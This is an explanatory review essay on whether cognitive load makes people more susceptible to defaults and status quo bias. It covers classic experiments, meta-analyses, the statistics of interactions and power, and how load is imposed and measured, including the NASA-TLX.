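# Does cognitive load make people more susceptible to defaults, status quo bias and other nudges?

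## Defaults, the status quo and a busy mind

People tend to keep preselected options and existing arrangements, and many writers say both tendencies get stronger when the mind is tired or busy. Suppose a traveller has just spent forty minutes rebooking a cancelled flight with an airline's chat assistant, comparing connections, finding a booking code and typing her passport number twice. The last screen offers travel insurance with the box already ticked, and she could untick it with one tap. Is she more likely to leave it ticked than if the rebooking had taken two minutes?

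If cognitive load makes people more likely to accept defaults, sellers who use pre-ticked boxes gain by tiring customers out first, and the makers of AI assistants have to account for long conversations changing what people agree to at the end. In hospitals, well-chosen defaults would help most on the shifts when staff have the least attention to spare. If load doesn't have this effect, there is no basis for that advice, though pre-ticked boxes may still sell plenty of insurance to tired and rested travellers alike.

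### The terms

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, such as the order of dishes on a menu or whether an insurance box is already ticked. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that steers choices without removing options or changing incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Moving fruit to eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but taxing cake or no longer offering it is not.

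A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, and the default effect is the rise in an option's share of choices when it becomes the default. Organ donation is the textbook case. *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* (2020) repeats the best-known figures, which Johnson and Goldstein published in 2003. In countries where citizens had to sign up as donors, between 4.25% and 27.5% had consented, compared with 85.9% to 99.98% in countries where they counted as donors unless they objected. Researchers still dispute how far these consent rates turn into actual donations.

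Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often because it is labelled as the current state of affairs. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias*, illustrate it with an economist who bought Bordeaux at about $10 a bottle and saw the auction price climb to $200. He would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another, so he prefers whatever number he happens to have. A default and a status quo often coincide, as when a subscription renews itself, but they can differ. The airline's insurance is the traveller's default even though she has never owned such a policy.

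Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited working memory and attention in use at a given moment. People use working memory to hold and handle information for a few seconds. Someone who is repeating a phone number to herself while a waiter asks for her order is under load.

### Staying put without a bias

Many people stay where they are for reasons other than bias, and experiments in this field are easy to misread if one forgets this. Samuelson and Zeckhauser, the economists who first demonstrated status quo bias in controlled experiments, warned in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) that "status quo inertia is not itself evidence of status quo bias", where inertia means only that people don't move.

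One of their tasks shows the difference between keeping an old choice and being biased toward it. Students leased aircraft for an imaginary airline in two successive years, and the business forecast changed in between. Of those who went from a good forecast to a bad one, 79% kept the fleet they had; of those who went the other way, 86% did. These rates alone don't establish bias, because a student who likes a large fleet in any economy will also keep it. A better test compares people who face the same forecast with different histories. Under good conditions, 64% leased the large fleet when it was their first decision, and 57% did so after a bad first year. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.60), so the task gives little evidence of bias even though most students kept their fleet. A later version with more options in the second year did show a clear effect, 87% against 66%.

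Staying with the status quo can also reflect a reasoned preference for it. A person who compared health plans carefully two years ago, and knows of nothing that has changed since, has good reason to keep hers. Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that analysis itself takes effort, so it can be sensible to do it once and rely on the result afterwards. This makes the effects of load harder to interpret, because rethinking a choice takes more effort for a tired person than for a rested one, and sticking with what she has may be a reasonable way to avoid that effort.

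Switching can involve fees, forms or a new commute, and when these outweigh the gain, staying is the right choice. Researchers can rarely separate this from bias in field data. At Harvard in the 1980s, only about 3% of employees changed health plan in a given year. To look for bias, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared long-standing staff with new staff, who had no existing plan to be attached to. Among those aged 52 to 61, half of the long-standing members were in the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, against 24.7% of the newcomers. Among the youngest group, the figures were 27.4% and 6.4%. But changing plans can mean changing doctors, and the only switch that long-standing members made in large numbers was to a cheaper version of the same plan, which let them keep choosing their own physician. Some of the apparent bias is probably loyalty to a doctor.

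### One option, three descriptions

The main experiment tried to remove such reasons. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard, more than three-quarters of them in the first year of an MBA. The students had 20 to 25 minutes and were not paid. Each question offered two, three or four options and came in several versions, of which each student saw only one. In the neutral version, all the options were new. In the others, one option was what the decision-maker already had. Any given option could therefore appear as neutral, as the status quo, or as an alternative to the status quo.

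In one question, students chose between college teaching jobs that differed in location, prestige, salary and chance of tenure. In the neutral version, they imagined having just finished a graduate degree and holding several offers. In the status quo version, they imagined already working at one of the colleges and being approached by colleagues elsewhere about the other jobs. When the choice was between an East Coast job and a West Coast job, 26% of students (8 of 31) chose the West Coast job if both were new offers, 79% (30 of 38) if they already had it, and 20% (4 of 20) if they already had the East Coast job.

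That is a dramatic result, and an untypical one. For most options the ordering came out as expected, with the highest share as status quo and the lowest as alternative: 46 of 66 cases fit it exactly. The sizes were usually more modest. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summed up all their choices in two equations, where N is an option's share under neutral wording:

share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

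share as an alternative = 0.83 × N

If two options would otherwise split the vote evenly, making one the status quo thus shifts the split to about 59% and 41%. Unpopular options gain the most. An option with a neutral share of 10% rises to about 25%, whereas one with 80% rises only to 83%. By the same formula, the West Coast job should have risen from 26% to a little under 40%, about half the share the 38 students gave it. With four jobs on offer, the same job drew 2% as a neutral option and 12% as the status quo. In a choice between two other jobs, the status quo label made little difference.

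Results like these vary a lot in groups of twenty or thirty students, and the first preregistered attempt to repeat the study, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, came more than thirty years later. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that the original tests had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. They ran four of the scenarios in their four-option form with American participants online, 311 people in a first round and 316 in a second a year later. The original result replicated in three scenarios, which involved a road-safety budget, an investment portfolio and the college jobs. For the jobs, the difference between an option's share as status quo and its share as alternative ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions on which 0.2 counts as small,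 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Not every comparison was statistically significant, but the pattern matched the one from 1988.

The fourth scenario's result did not replicate. A buyer who has been waiting for a car learns that a red one has come in, then finds out on the day of collection that three other colours are also available. The original students favoured whichever colour came first, but the online participants mostly had no preference.

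Xiao and colleagues offer several explanations that they could not test. An important one here is that the scenarios differ in the effort and risk of switching. Changing the car's colour takes only a word to the dealer and carries no risk. Changing jobs can mean moving house and making new friends, which the scenario never rules out, and people may also assume they know more about the college where they already work. So the bias vanished in the scenario that gave people the fewest sensible reasons to stay. This does not show that status quo bias is only a matter of switching costs, because the budget scenario involved no move and showed the strongest effect. But the college-jobs question, the most striking of the 1988 examples, is among the hardest to interpret. Researchers who study people's choices after a chatbot conversation have since reused the 1988 scenarios.

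### How large the effects are

The standard estimate of the default effect comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On the usual conversion, an effect of that size raises an option's share of choices from roughly 37% to 63%. Columbia Business School's account for general readers gives 27 percent, which agrees with this if it means percentage points.

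This is a big effect by the standards of behavioural science, but it varies widely. The meta-analysis reported an I² of 98%, which means that nearly all of the variation between the studies reflects real differences in the effect rather than sampling noise. Many of the studies found no effect, or found that the default backfired. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmentally friendly ones. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) contrasts the I² figure with a 2013 article that called default effects "both powerful and law-like". How busy people were when they chose is one of many possible explanations for the variation.

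Estimates of the average effect of nudges have fallen a long way. A meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of defaults and other interventions and found an average of d = 0.43. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, so an average of published results comes out too high. Two groups corrected for this publication bias by modelling which results get published. Szászi and colleagues got an average of −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over several such models and got 0.04. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) have since made the same kind of correction in a neighbouring field and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate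 climate change*.

Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Maier's group allowed for this in their original letter, writing that "some nudges might be effective" in a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022). Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected that an average over such different interventions is not very informative, whether it is 0.43 or zero. Maier's group agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation is an important issue. These corrections apply to all kinds of nudge pooled together, so they don't give a corrected figure for defaults. The 0.68 is probably too high, and it is not the effect to expect from any particular pre-ticked box.

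### The claim about load, stated as fact

Researchers have disputed the size of the basic effects, but the idea that load enlarges them has often been treated as common knowledge. For example, in *Strengthening HIV and HIV co‐morbidity care in low‐ and middle‐income countries*, Mishra, Mabuto and colleagues (2023) advise clinics on how to use behavioural economics and state without hedging that "the tendency to accept the status quo increases as cognitive load grows". They say busy clinicians passively accept the default and so fail to recommend a test or prescribe a drug. They cite one source for the general claim, a 2009 book chapter on the psychological advantage of the status quo.

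They also connect it to a pattern in clinics, where staff give fewer vaccinations to similar patients as the day goes on. The pattern fits the claim, but it has other possible explanations. A clinic that is running late has less time to talk anyone into a flu shot, so vaccinations would fall even if nobody became more attached to a default. The article also uses "cognitive load" to mean both the complexity of the decision and the mental work accumulated since the morning, which may not affect choices in the same way. Its practical advice may still be sound, since making preventive tuberculosis treatment the default prescription could help patients even if defaults influence a tired clinician no more than a fresh one.

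Such statements rest on a broader assumption that nudges work through automatic thinking, which makes little demand on working memory. *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* describes this as one of the most widespread beliefs about nudges, and one that experimenters had hardly examined. In 2020 its authors knew of only one published paper that had tested the idea on defaults. They also recognized that the assumption does not settle how cognitive load affects nudges. Load should strengthen nudges if it makes people rely more on mental shortcuts, but it should change very little if people rely on those shortcuts most of the time anyway.

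## What "more susceptible" means and what would show it

Load makes people more susceptible to a nudge if it increases the nudge's effect, which is different from the number of people who go along with it. Suppose 50% of travellers buy insurance when the box for it is already ticked and 30% buy it when the box is empty. The group's susceptibility to the ticked box is the difference, 20 percentage points, because the other 30% would have bought insurance anyway. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) similarly defines its title word as "susceptibility to being affected by a nudge".

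Most experiments can measure susceptibility only for groups. Each participant sees the box either ticked or empty, so nobody knows what that person would have done with the other version.

The claim that load makes people more susceptible therefore compares two differences, and testing it takes four groups: people with and without load, each split between those who see the option as the default and those who don't. The interaction is

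interaction = (default share − non-default share, under load) − (default share − non-default share, without load)

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. A positive value means load made people more susceptible, zero means load did not change the nudge's effect, and a negative value means load weakened it. The same formula works for status quo bias if we replace the default share with an option's share when it is the status quo, and the non-default share with its share when it is an alternative.

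### Three ways to keep a default more often

In this invented example, 30% of people without load choose an option when it is not the default, and 50% choose it when it is. The other rows show three possible effects of load.

| | Not the default | Default | Default effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without load | 30% | 50% | 20 points | |
| Under load, pattern (a) | 30% | 60% | 30 points | +10 points |
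| Under load, pattern (b) | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 0 |
| Under load, pattern (c) | 45% | 55% | 10 points | −10 points |

In every pattern, the share of people who keep the default is 50% without load and higher with it. Load makes people easier to nudge only in (a), but a researcher who studied only people with a default might well draw that conclusion from every pattern.

In (b), load makes the option more popular whether or not it is the default. After forty minutes of rebooking, the traveller with the cancelled flight may well want insurance more than she did that morning, and she might have ticked the box herself if it had been empty.

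Pattern (c) mostly reflects noisier choosing. People with less attention to spare may choose more at random, which pulls every share toward 50%. If half the loaded group flipped a coin, the shares would be 40% and 50%. Pattern (c) also includes a five-point rise in the option's popularity, whether or not it is the default. The default loses half its effect, but more people end up with it. Some evidence suggests that load makes choices noisier. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* describes a task in which people learned when to respond and when to hold back. Under load, they chose more at random, and the difference in value between the two actions affected their choices less.

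The unit of measurement can also change the answer. Suppose that without load, 10% of people choose an option when it isn't the default and 25% when it is, and that under load these shares are 30% and 50%. Load has increased the default effect from 15 to 20 percentage points, but the default now multiplies the odds of choosing the option by only 2.3 instead of 3. Researchers often analyse yes-or-no choices with logistic regression, which measures effects in odds, and Data Colada has warned that the sign of an interaction in such a model need not match the sign of its effect on the outcome. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* goes further and treats an interaction smaller than both main effects as uninterpretable, because it could be an artefact of the response scale. For a pre-ticked box, percentage points are the natural unit because they correspond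 to policies sold.

### How many people it takes

Interactions are much harder to detect than the effects they modify. A share p among n people has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances of its parts, and the standard error is the square root of that sum. An experiment has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The 2.8 is the usual significance threshold of 1.96 plus 0.84, which puts 80% of results beyond the threshold. The statistician Andrew Gelman uses this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

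For the 20-point default effect without load, there are two groups:

variance terms: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.46

n = 0.46 × (2.8 / 0.20)² ≈ 90 people per group, or 180 in all

For the 10-point interaction in (a), all four groups add noise:

variance terms: 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.91

n = 0.91 × (2.8 / 0.10)² ≈ 710 people per group, or about 2,850 in all

That is nearly 16 times as many people. The 16 in Gelman's title comes from the same reasoning. With a fixed total sample, an interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect. If the interaction is also half as large, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so detecting it takes 4², or 16, times as many people. The multiplier depends on the assumed size of the interaction, so an experimenter who expects load to change the default effect drastically needs fewer people. If the effect were zero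 for rested people and 40 points for people under load, the interaction would take no more people to detect than the average effect of 20 points.

Few theories of load predict anything so extreme, and 2,850 is not a pessimistic figure. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) estimates that it takes 5,575 participants to detect a typical interaction in which one condition weakens an effect without removing it. This is the pattern in (a), where the default still works on rested people but less well. The estimate is higher than 2,850 because it assumes smaller effects than the invented ones here.

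Suppose researchers ignore this and divide the 180 people who would be enough to detect the default effect into four groups of 45. They would have about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction in (a). Any significant estimate would also be badly wrong, because with so few people it would have to reach about 28 points, when the true interaction is 10.

This probably helps explain why published interactions so often fail to replicate. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of large replication projects in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They suspect the original studies had low power. Another possibility, raised in the analysis, is that researchers look for interactions among subgroups when the effect they predicted fails to appear.

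### Significant in one group only

A researcher might take a shortcut by testing the default effect separately in each group and reporting that load made people more susceptible if the effect is significant only under load.

Another invented experiment shows why this fails. It has 80 people in each of four groups. Without load, 24 people (30%) choose the option when it isn't the default and 35 (44%) when it is, with a p-value of about 0.07. Under load, the counts are 24 (30%) and 38 (48%), with a p-value of about 0.02. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the default had a significant effect only under load, but the difference between the two results comes from three people. The interaction is 3.75 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +25, so the experiment gives no evidence that load changed the default's effect.

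This matters even for p-values far from 0.05. As Gelman points out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), two identical experiments could easily produce p = 0.005 and p = 0.2, although most readers would call the first strong evidence and the second no evidence. The two estimates differ by only about one standard error of their difference.

The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who asked whether males and females responded differently to a treatment tested the interaction only 29% of the time. In the rest, they mostly compared which sex had a p-value below 0.05. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) recommend comparing the two effects directly in a single test, which here means testing the interaction between load and the nudge.

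### Not significant does not mean absent

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a non-significant interaction that load makes no difference. The experiment may have been too small to detect one. With 90 people per group and an observed interaction of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −20 to +20 points, so the data would be consistent with load doubling the default effect or eliminating it.

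Psychologists usually mistake a non-significant finding for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, coded 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake. This is a strict standard, because it counts softer wording such as calling two groups "similar". Still, only 4% to 8% of articles explicitly raised the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it.

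Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, modelled choices with and without load separately and concluded that status quo bias "was not influenced" by the load. But intervals computed from their own counts include effects of more than 10 points in either direction.

An equivalence test can support a finding of no meaningful effect. The researcher decides beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, say 10 points, and then tests whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond −10 or +10, the result is inconclusive.

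*Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, a study of university students in Peru, tested two non-significant interactions for equivalence to zero, with bounds of ±0.10 on its own scale. One interval ran from −0.063 to 0.023, so the researchers called that interaction equivalent to zero. The other ran from −0.010 to 0.102, slightly past the upper bound, so they said only that they had detected no significant effect.

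Equivalence tests need slightly more people than ordinary tests. If the true interaction were zero and the default effect 20 points with or without load, ruling out 10 points with 80% power would take about 790 people per group:

n = 0.92 × (2.93 / 0.10)² ≈ 790

The 2.93 replaces the earlier 2.8 because the estimate has to clear both bounds. The equivalence test in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* compared only the groups that saw the default. This takes fewer people, but it shows only whether load changed choices in those groups and doesn't test the interaction.

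The result also depends on the choice of bounds. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect, but this makes the bounds wide when resources are limited. With 100 people per group, a comparison of two averages can reliably rule out only differences of about 0.41 standard deviations or more, and the default effect in many studies is not much larger. A finding of equivalence therefore means little without knowing the bounds. A 3-point interaction would be negligible to a psychologist with 300 participants but important to an airline with ten million passengers.

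### Is keeping the default a mistake?

Even a well-established interaction of 10 points would not show that load makes people choose worse, because that depends on whether the default suits them. The same interaction would be helpful where a hospital has preselected the correct dose, and harmful where an airline has preselected insurance that most passengers don't need.

Supporters of nudging have long argued, as De Ridder and colleagues describe it, that nudges guide people who can't deliberate toward choices in their interest and do no harm to those who can. By that argument, greater susceptibility under load would be an advantage, since the help would go to the people who most need it. However, this assumes that the designer means well. De Ridder and colleagues conclude from the experiments they reviewed that people "cannot be nudged into something they do not want", which would limit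 the damage a bad default can do, but they also note how little research there is on the conditions under which nudges work.

A tired person may sensibly stick with an old choice to avoid rethinking it, and a busy person may sensibly follow a default because people often read defaults as recommendations. But the busy person may also be less able to judge whether the recommendation is trustworthy.

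Asking people how they feel about their choice helps a little. In the amenities experiment in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?*, people furnished an imaginary flat. Those who had the options preselected were slightly more satisfied afterwards (5.81 on a seven-point scale) than those who had to select them (5.45). But participants didn't have to live in the flat or pay the rent, and people can be satisfied with a poor choice if they never see the alternative.

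A better approach is to use choices that have a right answer and to score the nudge's effect separately from the quality of the choices. Hinson, Whitney and colleagues (2019) did this with gambles in *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice*. Participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble, and on most trials one option had the higher expected value, or average payoff. The sure amount was a gain on some trials and a loss on others, and people gambled more when it was a loss. The experimenters measured this difference, called the framing effect, and how often people picked the option with the higher expected value.

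Remembering five letters widened the framing gap by 10 points compared with no load. It also made people 17 points less likely to take a favourable gamble, so this group became more susceptible to framing and made worse choices. Remembering a single emotional word instead had no reliable effect on the quality of choices, although the framing gap appeared in one half of the session but not the other. With only about 19 people per group, the effect sizes are very uncertain, but a study that recorded only the framing gap would have missed the drop in favourable gambles taken.

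## How load is imposed and how it is measured

To test whether cognitive load makes people more likely to stick with defaults, experimenters have to impose load and then check that it worked. Asking participants to remember a number such as 73915048 imposes load only if they try to remember it, and online participants paid 60 pence may not bother. Careful experimenters therefore include a manipulation check, which measures whether the task imposed load. Without one, a finding that load made no difference could mean that nobody was under load.

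### Loads that people carry while they choose

Researchers impose concurrent load by giving people a second task to do while they choose. Economists mostly ask them to remember digits. In *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making*, Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2017) showed people an eight-digit number for six seconds, gave them 21 seconds to make a decision, and then allowed ten seconds to type the number back. The length follows from George Miller's 1956 argument that short-term memory holds about seven items, so eight digits should fill it, while one or two leave plenty of room. In *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, Deck and Jahedi (2015) compared one digit with eight. In *Increased associative interference under high cognitive load*, a study of how misleading associations disturb memory, Baror and Bar (2022) compared two digits with six.

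The load is still there at the moment of choice if people keep repeating the digits to themselves, and paying them for correct recall gives them a reason to. Deck and colleagues offered $35 for a correct number, about twice what they paid for a correct answer to one of their sums. They also asked for the number only after the full 21 seconds, so deciding quickly didn't end the effort any sooner. When the memory test comes straight after the choice, people can end the load sooner by hurrying, and the quickest way to deal with a pre-ticked box is to leave it ticked. More people could then keep the default because they are hurrying rather than because they lack attention.

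Remembering digits may interfere with choices that involve prices or odds. Remembering dots in a grid avoids this problem. In the amenities experiment in *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?*, participants saw a pattern of dots for 1.6 seconds in an empty 4 × 4 grid. The low-load group saw four dots in a straight vertical line, which is easy to remember as one shape. The high-load group saw five scattered dots, only two of them next to each other. Participants then chose the amenities for their imaginary flat and afterwards clicked on the cells where the dots had been. As with digits, the load lasts through the choice only for people who keep the pattern in mind.

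Updating tasks make it harder for people to drop the load while they decide. In an n-back task, a person responds whenever the current item in a stream matches the one n places earlier. Deck and colleagues used a 3-back version over headphones, with a spoken letter every three seconds. After K, S, F, K, the listener should click, because the second K matches the letter three places back. She then has to drop the first K and hold S, F and K, updating the set with every new letter. The letters started nine seconds before the decision appeared and continued until the time to decide ran out, so anyone still doing the task was under load during the choice, and missed matches would show who had stopped. However, the task also occupies the ears and the mouse hand, and it is harder to set up than a number on a screen.

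Experimenters use time pressure for the same purpose. Deck and colleagues gave people three seconds to make a one-click decision. Time pressure doesn't take up working memory, so it isn't load in the sense used here, but it leaves people less time to use their working memory.

### Work that comes before the choice

Prior load comes from a demanding task done before the choice, like the traveller's forty minutes of rebooking. By the time she reaches the insurance box, she has typed her passport number and no longer has to remember it.

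That kind of load may fade within seconds. Pupils widen when people hold more in mind, and an experiment summarized in *Sample records for cognitive load task*, a listing on Science.gov, tracked them during a digit-memory task in which the load sometimes dropped suddenly. The pupil's response to the drop decayed with a time constant of roughly one to five seconds, which means that about 95% of it would be gone within three to fifteen seconds. Pupil size is only a proxy for attention, but this suggests that the traveller's working memory is free again almost at once, and that if the rebooking affects her choice, it does so through something slower, such as tiredness or irritation.

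Baror and Bar tried to produce that slower kind of load by having people do the whole experiment twice. Memory accuracy fell from 95% in the first round to 92% in the second, mostly because misleading associations interfered more. People may have been tired, or they may have had more word pairs to confuse because they had learned more by then.

The chatbot experiments by Pilli and Nallur combine prior and concurrent load. In the complex dialogue, people compared four items, such as musicians, before making a choice. The first musician plays three shows at 2,000 units each and has four stars. The second plays twice as many shows at the same rate. The third plays as many shows as the second at half the first one's rate. The fourth plays as many shows as the second at the third one's rate, and has two stars fewer than the first. After each comparison, the chatbot asked which musician they preferred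 and why. It then told them to remember the fourth one for later and went on to the choice. People who followed this instruction had to keep six shows, 1,000 units and two stars in mind while they decided. This concurrent load was smaller than the prior load, but an effect on choices could have come from either. The comparison group answered six simple questions, such as whether they liked pop music, and had nothing to remember.

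### Whether different tasks impose the same load

Most experiments use a single load task, so it is hard to tell whether a null result reflects load in general or only that task. Deck and colleagues had 120 people at Chapman University each make 20 decisions without load and 20 under each of four conditions: digits, dots, the 3-back task and time pressure. The decisions included sums such as 7 × 16, visual puzzles, and choices between a sure amount and a gamble.

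Digits and the 3-back task had similar effects. People got more sums and puzzles wrong and gambled less. Part of the digits' effect on sums could come from people mixing up numbers, but the spoken letters worsened sums about as much, which counts against that explanation. Time pressure had the largest effects, but some of them probably come from people running out of time, since many could not solve even the trivially easy puzzles that the experimenters had included as controls. The dot pattern pushed results in the same direction as the other tasks but did not significantly worsen either sums or puzzles.

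This is a worry for the amenities experiment, which used dot patterns and found no effect of load on the default. But its load may well have been heavier than Deck and colleagues' load, because they showed their patterns for almost twice as long (three seconds) and its pattern was one that earlier researchers had used as an "extra high load".

Deck and colleagues also found that the people most affected by one task tended to be the most affected by the others (p < 0.001 for every pair of tasks). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured each effect as a change from the same no-load block. With only four real questions of each type per block, a lucky score in the no-load block makes the drop look large under every task. Even if load affected everybody equally and only luck varied, two such changes would correlate at about 0.5, which is easily significant with 120 people.

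A second analysis avoids most of this problem. People whose arithmetic worsened most while they were remembering digits also became more cautious about gambles and did worse on puzzles, and luck on the sums should not affect those other answers. Deck and Jahedi reported something similar in 2015. The people whose arithmetic dropped most when they had to remember eight digits instead of one accounted for much of the effect on other choices. So people probably do differ in how much a given load impairs them, and an average over everyone can hide an effect on the most sensitive.

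### The NASA Task Load Index

The best-known questionnaire for measuring load is the NASA-TLX, in which people rate a task's workload on six scales. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it to measure the workload of flight crews. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes several years of research in which people rated ten possible sources of workload across 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to flight simulations. The final version keeps six of these sources.

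People mark each scale on a line from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The original procedure then shows them all 15 possible pairs of scales and asks which of the two mattered more to the workload. The number of times a person picks a scale becomes its weight. The traveller might answer like this after rebooking her flight (the ratings are invented):

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Times picked | Rating × times picked |
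|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding the task was | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding it was | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace was | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | How successful she was (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 50 | 2 | 100 |
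| Total | | 300 | 15 | 990 |

weighted score = 990 / 15 = 66

unweighted score = 300 / 6 = 50

The unweighted or "raw" score, an average of the six ratings, is now much more common because it saves time, according to *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a 2026 study of nurses using infusion pumps. *Cognitive tasks and combined statistical methods* reports that the two scores correlate strongly in the French version, so they usually rank tasks similarly. They can still differ a lot for one person, as they do here.

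*Weight watchers* points out that anyone who answers the 15 comparisons consistently produces a strict ranking of the scales, so the weights are always 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whatever the task. The top scale counts for a third of the score, the bottom one counts for nothing, and no two scales can be equally important.

Even without the weights, an average of six different ratings may not mean much. Suppose a porter spends the same forty minutes hauling suitcases and rates mental demand at 20, physical demand at 90, and the other four scales at 60, 30, 70 and 30. His unweighted score is also 50, although the work took little thought. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a warning by Kosch and colleagues that a combined score can hide the separate factors in this way. *Subjective Workload and Cognitive Failure Among Emergency Nurses* treats the six scales as distinct components of workload,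 so they needn't rise and fall together.

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to adding the index's ratings together because of their level of measurement. If a rating only puts tasks in order, so that 80 is more than 60 but not by any definite amount, there is no good reason to add it to another rating. Adding 20 points of frustration to 20 points of physical demand also assumes that both add equally to workload.

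In experiments on load and choice, it is easiest to look at the NASA-TLX scales separately, because an average can hide a large change in one of them. A digit task that raised mental demand from 30 to 80 and changed nothing else would raise the unweighted average by only about 8 points. Pilli and Nallur reported each scale. In their status quo experiment, mental demand averaged 1.97 after the simple dialogue and 3.28 after the complex one, on a much shorter response scale than the original (d = 1.08). Effort also rose clearly (d = 0.77) and physical demand barely changed (d = 0.26), as one would want from a mental load. Comparing averages across studies is riskier because, as *Design Matters* (2025) notes, researchers have no standard layout for the scales or standard rule for rounding the answers. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI*, a review by Babaei, Dingler and colleagues of its use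 in research on human-computer interaction, found severe problems in how people apply it.

### Asking only about effort

Many researchers skip the questionnaire and ask one question, such as how much mental effort the task took. A single rating avoids disputes over how to weight or average several items, and it is short enough to repeat after every task. But it can't show whether a high rating came from difficulty, hurry or annoyance, and a careless answer affects the score more than it would in a questionnaire with several items.

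The amenities experiment measured load with four questions on a seven-point scale: how difficult the dots were to remember, how much effort this took, how preoccupied people were with it, and how easy it was (reverse-scored). The high-load group averaged 4.09 and the low-load group 1.58. This difference is very large for psychology (d = 2.31), so it is hard to argue that the manipulation did nothing. But 4.09 is near the middle of the scale, so the typical high-load participant found five scattered dots moderately hard to remember. All four questions were also about the dots, and a person can find a pattern hard to remember and still have enough attention left to read a list of amenities. The ratings therefore show that the tasks differed in difficulty, but not how much attention the harder one left free.

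Effort ratings are also hard to interpret when people give up. Someone who saw the scattered dots and decided not to bother could truthfully report that they were very difficult and that she had spent no effort on them.

### Reading a recall test

A recall task tests whether people remember what they were told to hold in mind. Expecting the test gives them a reason to carry the load, and their answers are evidence of whether they did. That evidence is hard to interpret, because good and poor recall each have at least two explanations.

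Researchers have interpreted recall in opposite ways. In their first experiment, Baror and Bar found that people remembered 93% of the two-digit strings and 69% of the six-digit ones, and took the lower figure as a sign that the high-load group had less spare capacity. Pilli and Nallur took better recall as a sign that people had been under load. Both interpretations can be right, because Baror and Bar compared groups with different tasks, while Pilli and Nallur compared people with the same task. A longer string is harder to remember, but among people given the same string, those who remember it are more likely to have tried. Deck and colleagues treat the success rate as a lower bound on how many people were under load, because some will have tried hard and failed.

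In the chatbot experiment, people's recall after the complex dialogue correlated with the mental demand they reported at r = 0.105 (p = 0.013, n = 556). Pilli and Nallur say this supports their manipulation. The correlation is probably not zero (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.19), but it is weak evidence because the two measures share only about 1% of their variance.

An invented group of 100 people shows what a correlation of that size can look like:

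| | Says the task was demanding | Says the task was easy |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers correctly | 35 carried the load | 19 had room to spare, or took notes |
| Remembers wrongly | 25 tried and were overloaded | 21 gave up |

The correlation between remembering and finding the task demanding is 0.11 here, although 40 of the 100 people were under little or no load. People who carried the load and people who gave up raise the correlation, while the other two groups lower it. One would expect a weak positive correlation from a mixture of all four groups, and it doesn't show how many people belong to each.

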